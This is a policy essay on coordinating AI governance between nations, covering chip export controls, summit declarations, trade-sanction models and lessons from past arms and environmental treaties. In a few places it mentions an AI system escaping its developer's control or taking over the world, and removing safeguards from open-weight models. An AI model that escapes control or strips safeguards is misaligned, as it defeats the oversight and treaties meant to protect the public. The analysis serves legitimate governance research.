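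Dasdan rates governing transformative AI as a harder coordination problem than climate change or nuclear weapons, but the index behind that ranking is heuristic, so it deserves little weight. The paper's Lean-checked theorems show what follows from given payoffs, but they can't establish what payoffs the American and Chinese governments actually face.

### Would developers move to lax countries?

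If a few countries adopted strict rules, some developers might leave, but a frontier developer would find this difficult because it needs so much equipment and electricity. SpaceXAI's 615,000 H100 equivalents would draw about 860 megawatts at roughly 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, which is close to the output of a large nuclear reactor. Newer chips need less power for the same work, but few countries could spare that much electricity at short notice.

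American export rules make it harder for developers to escape American law by moving abroad. In November 2026, the United States began to require licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying companies based in the United States, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An American developer can therefore build data centres in Malaysia without a licence, provided it reports the shipments and meets the other conditions. It would lose the exclusion if it moved its headquarters there.

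Staff are more mobile than data centres. MIRI's drafters think only a few hundred people are critical to frontier development, and a rich government could offer them a lot to move. But the government of the country they leave may object. Manus, a start-up that built AI agents on other companies' models, moved from China to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December. China's commerce ministry reviewed the deal even though Manus had become a Singaporean company.

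Moving AI work to a country with lax rules is most plausible when the work needs little computing power. A small team could fine-tune an open-weight model almost anywhere, remove its safeguards and publish the result. These countries are therefore a serious obstacle to preventing misuse today, but they are unlikely to attract a whole frontier laboratory soon. They could still become important if they host a frontier laboratory's computers. A government with several hundred thousand foreign-owned chips on its territory could seize them, and would then need only the staff and the model to run a frontier laboratory of its own.

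### Chip controls as a substitute for agreement

The United States can limit China's access to American chips without China's consent. It has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access through the cloud a "path of least resistance" around the controls.

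An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 aims to close this route. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it brings protections for remote access into line with those for physical shipments. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers foreign subsidiaries whose ultimate parent company is based in one of these countries. Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, or they may face restrictions on future chips.

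"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure American officials use to compare chips. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is around 760 of them. At MIRI's optimistic rate of $10^{15}$ useful operations per second per chip, training Kimi K2.5 on that many would take

$$\frac{5.8 \times 10^{24}}{760 \times 10^{15}} \approx 7.6 \times 10^6 \text{ seconds}$$

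or about three months. Grok 4 would take about 21 years. The limit would rule out brute-force training at the frontier but not a single run by an efficient developer, although that developer would have nothing left for experiments. It could also rent from several data centres that each stayed below the limit, since the rule adds them together only if they work as a linked whole.

The rule seems likely to slow Moonshot down. The company expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign data centres, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). It released Kimi K2.5 in January and K3 in July. If each new model were still three months behind the frontier at release, the lag just before the next release would grow from about nine months to 15. Moonshot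 would still publish its models, though defenders would have more time to prepare for them.

American policy is inconsistent, however. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China gives it high-end computing power it would otherwise lack. The November rule controls the movement of chips, but regulating chip rental may require a new law. The House passed a bill to do this in January, as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains, but Congress has not enacted it. The November rule also abolished an export category that officials had announced in 2025 but not enforced, which covered the weights of the most advanced closed models.

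The main objection to export controls is that they push China to make its own chips sooner. Rhodium Group's *All In* described the October 2023 controls as a bet that time and innovation were on America's side even as China tried to replace American technology. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* argues that US officials repeatedly underestimated Chinese workarounds. They had tried to hold Chinese chip making at the 14- to 16-nanometre generation, but in September 2023 Huawei sold a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. Developers could also make up for weaker chips by using more of them, though less efficiently.

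China wanted to make its own advanced chips long before 2022, so the export controls can't be the only reason it is trying. It hasn't caught up yet, or renting American chips abroad would not matter so much to Moonshot. The controls probably delay China at the frontier, perhaps by several years, while guaranteeing Chinese chipmakers a larger domestic market.

Export controls on chips are a poor replacement for safety rules. A licence depends on where a company is based, not on how carefully it trains its models, so a cautious Chinese laboratory is restricted as much as a reckless one. The controls also don't stop American developers from racing. And if China builds a complete chip supply chain of its own, the United States could no longer threaten to cut off its chips. That threat is one of the few ways to enforce an agreement with China, so there is a strong case for negotiating one while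 the United States can still make it.

### What governments have signed

| Agreement | Who joined or declined | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, plus the EU | No |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | No |
| Paris declaration, 2025 | 64 signatories, including China but not the US or UK | No |
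| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US, China and UK | No |
| Council of Europe convention | Open to countries worldwide | Yes, countries that ratify it |
| US–China dialogue, 2026 | Both governments | Has produced no published binding terms |
| Manchester Compact | A British proposal to the G20 | Not yet agreed |

A country's refusal to sign an AI declaration is weaker evidence of its position on safety rules than it seems. The United States and Britain both refused to sign the declaration at the Paris summit, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation, while the British government complained that the text was too vague about global governance and national security. Özcan and colleagues note that the declaration endorsed open-source AI without addressing the particular problems of advanced models.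 Signing it did not require a country to restrict what its developers published.

The US–China dialogue includes the two governments that matter most, and the incident channel they agreed on in September could be useful even without a treaty. But neither side has accepted inspections or a limit on the AI models its companies may train.

Britain now wants to bring in the countries that remain outside AI safety rules. Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed the Manchester Compact on 30 November 2026, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Its four guardrails are human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and beneficial use. The UK's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The G20 is a sensible forum because it includes countries that host frontier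 developers and several that might later, such as France, South Korea and Saudi Arabia.

Its declarations have no legal force, however, so the compact would bind developers only if governments wrote it into their own laws. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain has no timetable for an AI law because Burnham wants international principles first. If other governments take the same view, each will wait for the others. Krasodomski argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) that the effort needs the United States and China to take part. President Trump rejected global AI regulation days before Burnham spoke.

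Burnham hopes for agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027, though he accepts that governments may have to introduce safeguards sooner. At its recent pace, Moonshot would publish two more major models before the summit.

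## How past global agreements dealt with holdouts and cheating producers

Burnham's compact would have no legal force, but governments have made binding treaties on ozone-destroying gases and on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. They have also worked together to eradicate smallpox and polio. In nearly all of these efforts, some countries refused to take part or some producers cheated. The consequences ranged from a slightly slower recovery of the ozone layer to a secret Soviet program that turned smallpox into a weapon.

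### Shutting outsiders out of the CFC trade

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. They drift high into the atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. The damage follows the summation rule because it depends on total emissions, wherever they come from. *Why Cooperate?* (Anomaly, 2009), a review of Scott Barrett's book of the same name, therefore puts ozone among the problems that need cooperation from some or most countries but not all.

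A few holdouts could still have spoiled the result, because factories could have moved to countries that hadn't banned CFCs and sold the gas back to those that had. Economists call this leakage. The 1987 Montreal Protocol dealt with it by restricting CFC trade with holdouts. *Article 4*, the trade rules published by the UN Environment Programme, required members to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-members starting in 1990 and exports to them starting in 1993. Members also promised to discourage sales of CFC technology to non-members. A country could avoid the trade bans without joining if it obeyed the limits and reported its data.

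The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 countries that accounted for two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the ozone-depleting substances it controlled. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. According to *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008), members never had to impose the protocol's restrictions on trade with non-members, because the threat was enough. The protocol also rewarded participation through a fund that covered poorer countries' compliance costs. Rich countries had paid $2.27 billion into it by July 2007.

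It is hard to say how much the trade threat contributed to the protocol's success. *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2022) found that countries that opened up to trade tended to ratify the protocol's amendments faster, which fits Barrett's account but doesn't prove it. But *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* gives several reasons the problem was unusually easy to solve. Reasonable substitutes for CFCs existed, skin cancer is a danger everyone understands, and for most countries the benefits of acting exceeded the costs. Barrett adds that the companies making CFCs were the best placed to sell the replacements.

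The AI equivalent of a cheap substitute would be an alignment method with a very low alignment tax. If a safe system were almost as capable and cheap as an unsafe one, a holdout would gain little by refusing it.

### Turning enforcement into coordination

Scott Barrett (1997), in *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements*, explained how a threat to restrict trade can work without anyone carrying it out. Normally each country is tempted to free ride, so it has to be forced to contribute. But if contributors trade freely only with each other, a country may want to contribute once enough of its trading partners do. Governments then only have to coordinate their decisions to contribute, without punishing anyone.

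A later model by Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, shows where the balance tips. Suppose there are $N$ identical countries. Each gains $g$ by not contributing, and free trade with each partner is worth $v$. Members put tariffs on outsiders, who retaliate. If $k$ of the other countries join, a country that joins too keeps its trade with those $k$, while one that stays out keeps its trade with the remaining $N-1-k$. Joining is better if

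$$vk - v(N-1-k) > g$$

which means that

$$k > \frac{N-1}{2} + \frac{g}{2v}$$

Suppose there are five countries and $g=3$. If $v$ is 3, a country wants to join once three others have. If $v$ is 1, it wants to join only once all four others have. In both cases, no country wants to go first. A minimum-participation clause solves this because the treaty binds nobody until enough countries have signed. A government risks nothing by signing early, and once the treaty takes effect, the remaining countries have a reason to join.

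Barrett and Dannenberg tested this with groups of five German students, using the same numbers. Each group voted four times on whether to link trade to the public good. In one version, a single vote imposed the link on everyone. In the other, the link needed three or four votes, depending on the value of trade, and those who voted for it then had to contribute.

| Who could impose the link | Trade worth 3 per partner | Trade worth 1 per partner |
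|---|---|---|
| Any one player | 19 of 20 groups tried it, 15 coordinated well | All 20 groups tried it, fewer than half coordinated well |
| A large enough majority | 19 of 20 groups tried it, almost all coordinated well | Three quarters of groups tried it and coordinated well |

A single eager player was more likely than a majority to get the link tried at first, but a majority was more likely to make it work. Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups earned more overall under the majority rule. For AI, this favours a treaty that takes effect only once a critical group has joined over one government imposing penalties and hoping others will join.

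However, the critical group for AI may be only the United States and China. With two countries, $v$ must be greater than $g$, so trade with the other has to be worth more to each country than the advantage of ignoring the rule. A government that expects the leading AI to decide the balance of world power might well give up the trade. A larger club has more leverage because an outsider loses trade with more partners. With ten countries, trade with each partner only has to be worth more than a ninth of $g$. This added leverage partly answers the worry that agreement gets harder as more governments have to comply, provided that nobody is bound before enough have signed.

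The model also requires governments to know where a catastrophe begins, so that they can coordinate on staying clear of it. If they are uncertain about that threshold, they are again tempted to free ride, according to a summary of Barrett's work in Ruhr University Bochum's *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021). Laboratory experiments in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* suggest that the uncertainty may need to shrink to between 10% and 30% of the threshold's value. Nobody can place the dangerous level of AI training nearly that precisely, and MIRI's drafters call their own limits best guesses.

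### Threats that nobody believes

A trade threat works only if the countries making it are willing to carry it out. In 2002, the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization ruled them illegal. The European Union prepared tariffs on American products, including Florida citrus fruit, shortly before an election year in which Florida mattered a great deal. President Bush withdrew the steel tariffs before the European ones began. Barrett considers the European threat credible because the tariffs would have harmed only their target.

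Under the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, a country that exceeded its first limit by 100 tonnes was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But the country had to impose this penalty on itself, and it could first negotiate a looser limit for that period. Other members could also suspend an offender's right to trade emission permits, but suspending a large seller would raise permit prices, which gave buyers a reason to object.

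Barrett warns that more severe threats are usually less credible. Governments that expect penalties may also weaken the rules to avoid them. A country penalised under an agreement it considers unfair may retaliate and start a trade war. The economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" that would put tariffs on outsiders, but his analysis assumed that all countries would agree beforehand not to retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg reply that such a promise lacks credibility. MIRI's draft treaty asks its members for a similar promise about strikes on their data centres.

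The Montreal Protocol's threat to restrict trade with non-members was believable because the restrictions would have served members' own interests by keeping CFC production from moving abroad. Chip sanctions may also protect the countries that impose them, but they reduce chipmakers' sales, which helps explain why the United States has allowed H200 sales to China while restricting other chips. Governments could come closer to the Montreal model by closing their markets to AI services from developers that refuse inspection. Their own developers, having paid for safety, would then support the ban instead of lobbying against it.

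Even this would leave a large gap, because a customs officer can't tell whether the designers of an imported car used a forbidden AI model. The Montreal Protocol's negotiators had a similar problem with goods that were made using CFCs but no longer contained any. Experts found a ban on those goods impractical, and members never adopted one. Closing the civilian market would also do little to discourage a government that wanted AI for its army.

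### The illegal CFC-11 emissions

Members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to end production of CFC-11, used mainly in foam, by 2010. Measurements at 13 remote sites by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and an international research network then showed that the gas was disappearing from the atmosphere too slowly. According to NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature’s 18 February 2021* (2021), somebody was probably making new CFC-11 without reporting it.

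| Period | World emissions, tonnes a year | Eastern China, tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56,000 | 7,200 |
| 2014–2017 (world figure includes 2018) | 70,000 | 15,000 |
| 2019 | 52,000 | 5,000 |

The remote sites could show that emissions had risen but not exactly where. To find the source, Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, used measurements from stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. They used wind data to trace the polluted air mainly to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Emissions of two related chemicals rose and fell along with those of CFC-11, which was further evidence of new production.

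Researchers announced the problem in 2018, about five years after emissions began to rise. China inspected factories and tightened enforcement, and by 2019 most of the extra emissions had stopped. The inspectors found only a small part of the illegal production that the air measurements implied, so a treaty that relied on inspections alone might have missed most of it. No country had to impose a trade ban. Outside measurements and embarrassment seem to have been enough, perhaps because the factories were also breaking Chinese law and the government had little to gain by protecting them.

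NOAA expects the episode to add less than 2.5% to atmospheric chlorine from long-lived gases, as long as production stays low, but foam from those years will keep leaking. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) said scientists had located the source of at least half the unexpected emissions but could not tell whether all of them had stopped. They still expected the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover by about 2066.

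A legal exemption in the Montreal Protocol may do more harm than the cheating did. The protocol doesn't restrict ozone-destroying chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, explain that negotiators assumed only 0.5% of these chemicals would escape. The study projects 3.6%, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*. Without further measures, these emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions by 6 to 11 years. Similarly, if AI laws exempt armies, or models that companies use only internally, most of the danger could come from legal activity.

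Detection also needs continued funding. The World Meteorological Organization has warned that the ability to track the ozone layer's recovery is disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

### Nuclear weapons

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, let the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons by 1967 keep them. The other members agreed not to acquire them, in return for help with civilian nuclear power and a promise of disarmament talks. The treaty is therefore better evidence about slowing the spread of a dangerous technology than about persuading the leading countries to stop.

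India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India's first test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on conditions for their sales. In 2008, at American urging, the group exempted India from its central condition, although India still hadn't joined the treaty. By then the suppliers saw India as a valuable partner and no longer wanted to punish it.

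Supplier controls also failed to contain knowledge. In the 1970s, the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, where he had worked for a contractor to a uranium enrichment company. Centrifuges can enrich uranium for reactors or for bombs. Khan used the designs in Pakistan's weapons program, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through middlemen and workshops in several countries. The network made its first deal with Iran in 1987. Western intelligence services followed parts of it for years, but it collapsed only after they seized a shipment of centrifuge parts on its way to Libya in October 2003.

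International inspectors failed badly in Iraq, where they checked the sites the government had declared while it ran a secret weapons program elsewhere. They learned how large the program was only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. An additional agreement, available since 1997, gives inspectors wider access, but joining it is voluntary.

Despite these failures, nuclear weapons have spread much more slowly than many people expected, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The four outside the treaty held about 490 of the world's roughly 12,200 warheads at the start of 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

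Each new nuclear state adds to the danger, but the restraint of the others still counts. Nonproliferation is therefore closer to a weaker-link problem than to a weakest-link one, in which the least restrained state alone would determine the outcome. The world has tolerated gaps in nonproliferation mainly because of deterrence. A government with a few bombs knows that using them would bring retaliation. An AI developer's government can be deterred in the same way, but an AI system that has escaped its developer's control may have nothing that anyone can threaten.

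### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without any inspectors. The Soviet Union was a founding member, but it was already expanding a secret weapons program that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organization that claimed to make medicines and vaccines.

In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but couldn't prove it. In 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons program. American and British officials then pressed the Soviet government for visits to its laboratories. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that Russia had inherited an illegal program. Scientists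 later showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the facility.

The world took almost two decades to confirm one of the largest treaty violations in history, even with a fatal accident as a clue. The convention still has no inspectors. The United States rejected a draft inspection agreement in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats while exposing commercial and defence secrets. AI companies and armies could make the same objection, and it would have some merit.

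Misuse of biological weapons is close to a pure weakest-link problem, because a contagious pathogen released from one laboratory can spread everywhere. No such spread happened, which shows that the Soviet Union never used its worst weapons, but not that the rest of the world had any defence against them.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has inspectors and, like the Montreal Protocol, limits trade. Members may not trade the most dangerous chemicals with nonmembers, and since 2000 the ban has also covered a second group with some commercial uses. After the treaty received the 65 ratifications it needed to take effect, American chemical companies warned that they could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the United States stayed out. The Senate approved the treaty five days before it took effect.

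Syria stayed outside the treaty until 2013 despite trade pressure. That August, its forces killed hundreds of people with the nerve agent sarin in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, and Syria, encouraged by Russia, joined within weeks. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped remove and destroy, but it hadn't declared everything. Investigators concluded that Syrian forces used sarin again in 2017 and chlorine in 2018. Russia blocked action in the UN Security Council, and the treaty's members eventually suspended Syria's voting rights. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, inspectors drew up a list of more than 100 sites to check.

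The harm was terrible but mostly local, so total harm grows roughly with the number of violators, as under summation. Other members could keep destroying their own weapons, and by July 2023 they had destroyed all their declared stocks.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a rule that could be useful in an AI treaty. Any member can demand a surprise inspection of another, and the governing council can stop it only with a three-quarters majority. Under MIRI's draft AI treaty, one founding member could apparently block an inspection alone. No member of the chemical convention is known to have demanded a surprise inspection, perhaps because governments fear that the search will find nothing or that the accused country will demand one in return.

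### Smallpox and polio

Disease eradication is the clearest weakest-link case, but it can also be a coordination problem. According to the Bochum summary of Barrett's smallpox model, a country loses by eliminating the disease alone, because it must still protect itself from infection from abroad. It gains if every other country eliminates the disease too, because it can then stop vaccinating. Governments therefore need reassurance and practical help more than punishment.

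Smallpox infected perhaps 10 to 15 million people a year in 1967, when the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign against it. Health workers searched for outbreaks and vaccinated the people around each patient, so they didn't have to reach everyone in a country. The last natural case appeared in Somalia in October 1977, and experts certified the eradication in December 1979 (Bhattacharya, 2008). *The World Health Organization and global smallpox eradication* (Bhattacharya, 2008) gives much of the credit to field workers and local communities, who had considerable influence on how and when each campaign succeeded. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* (Cohen, 2019) describes smallpox as the only human pathogen ever eradicated.

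Because the global campaign against smallpox succeeded, countries stopped vaccinating, which left most people unprotected against a stolen or synthetic smallpox virus. The Soviet Union had proposed the campaign in 1958 and donated huge amounts of vaccine, but it also secretly prepared smallpox for use as a weapon while other countries were ending vaccination.

Polio has been harder to eradicate. It paralysed an estimated 350,000 people in 1988, when the global campaign began. In 2023, countries reported only 12 cases caused by the wild virus, all in Afghanistan and Pakistan. The number rose to 99 in 2024 and fell to about 40 in 2025. Conflict, bans on door-to-door vaccination and attacks on health workers have left some children unprotected. Trust also fell after the CIA used a fake vaccination campaign in its search for Osama bin Laden. Most infections cause no symptoms, so health workers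 test sewage as well as looking for paralysed children.

Trade sanctions wouldn't help here, because the governments concerned have often wanted to cooperate but couldn't reach every district. Similarly, a government might sign an AI safety treaty sincerely but lack the staff to find a hidden computing cluster or a criminal group using an open-weight model.

A goal can follow the weakest-link rule even when people's safety does not. Polio can't be eradicated while it still spreads in a few places, but a vaccinated child in Denmark is safe whatever happens in Pakistan. Until polio is eradicated, every country has to keep vaccinating, because the virus can return where vaccination lapses. Malawi and Mozambique had cases in 2021 and 2022 from a strain that originated in Pakistan.

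### Comparing the cases

| Case | Closest rule | Holdouts or cheats | How others found out | Pressure or help | Harm from the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Summation | Illegal CFC-11 producers, at least partly in eastern China | Air measurements, after about five years | Trade threat, aid, publicity | Small delay in recovery |
| Nuclear weapons | Weaker-link | India, Israel, Pakistan, North Korea, the Khan network | Tests, intelligence, seized cargo | Export controls, sanctions, diplomacy | Four more nuclear states, no use in war |
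| Biological weapons | Weakest-link for contagious agents | Soviet Union | An accident and a defector, after almost two decades | Private diplomacy | At least 66 deaths, far worse possible |
| Chemical weapons | Roughly summation | Syria | Attacks, then investigation | Trade limits, threat of force | Hundreds of deaths or more |
| Smallpox | Weakest-link | None by the end | Door-to-door searches | Vaccine, money, staff | None after eradication |
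| Polio | Weakest-link for eradication, not for each country's safety | Areas in Afghanistan and Pakistan that vaccinators can't reach | Paralysed children, sewage tests | Vaccine, money, negotiation | Dozens of cases a year, endless vaccination |

Six cases are too few to test a theory, and their features tend to occur together. The ozone treaty, for example, had good monitoring, cheap substitutes and a believable threat, so nobody can tell which of these an AI agreement could do without.

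### What carries over to AI

Large data centres may be even easier to spot than uranium enrichment plants. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker examined three kinds of nuclear agreement and concluded that, with preparation, checking compliance with rules on AI development that needs thousands of specialized chips could be no harder than what nuclear inspectors have managed before. Governments would need to develop affordable ways to check what chips are doing without exposing secrets, and build a partial inspection system early so that they could expand it quickly if the political will appeared.

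Small-scale AI work is much more like biology, where harmful and legitimate work can be hard to tell apart. A laboratory growing anthrax for a weapon can resemble one growing it for a vaccine, and a computer fine-tuning a model for crime looks the same from outside as one doing customer service. AI work also leaves no trace comparable to CFC-11 in the air. Publishing a dangerous model reveals it, but too late for correction. Defectors like Pasechnik and whistleblowers may be the best source of information about secret models, which is a good argument for the protections in MIRI's draft.

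AI chips come from even fewer suppliers than nuclear equipment does, which is probably the most encouraging similarity. But the Khan network got round supplier controls by stealing designs and finding new manufacturers. Its customers then needed years to turn Khan's drawings into working centrifuges, while someone who steals a model's weights may not need to manufacture anything and can run them as soon as enough chips are available.

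The historical cases are most misleading about how quickly cheating must be detected. Illegal CFC-11 emissions were announced five years after they began, but they did little lasting damage in that time because ozone loss builds up slowly. At its recent pace, Moonshot would put out about ten major model releases in five years. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a hidden cluster could after five years do work that would have needed one 243 times as large at the start. An AI treaty that took as long to detect cheating as the Montreal Protocol did would probably be useless, however good its penalties were.

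Researchers also disagree about whether weapons treaties are the right comparison. In *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), Akash Wasil and colleagues studied nuclear, chemical, biological and export-control agreements, especially past violations of them. They think these cases offer useful lessons for AI about verification, enforcement and adapting to technical change. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) that AI is a general-purpose technology that spreads through commerce. They prefer rules for particular uses and industries to a nuclear-style regime. Toner's uranium comparison raises a similar doubt.

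Their objections are strong against any plan to control AI in general, but weaker against a rule that covers only the largest training runs, because those runs need scarce equipment and few organizations can afford them. Even then, as costs fell, controlling these runs would slowly become less like controlling nuclear weapons and more like controlling biological weapons, which governments have never found a reliable way to police.

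The world has survived violations of all the weapons treaties. That doesn't reassure MIRI's drafters about superintelligence, but someone who expects defenders to contain a single failure can conclude that an agreement with gaps is still well worth having. These cases can't settle the disagreement, because no violator had anything that could have taken over the world by itself, as MIRI fears a superintelligence could.
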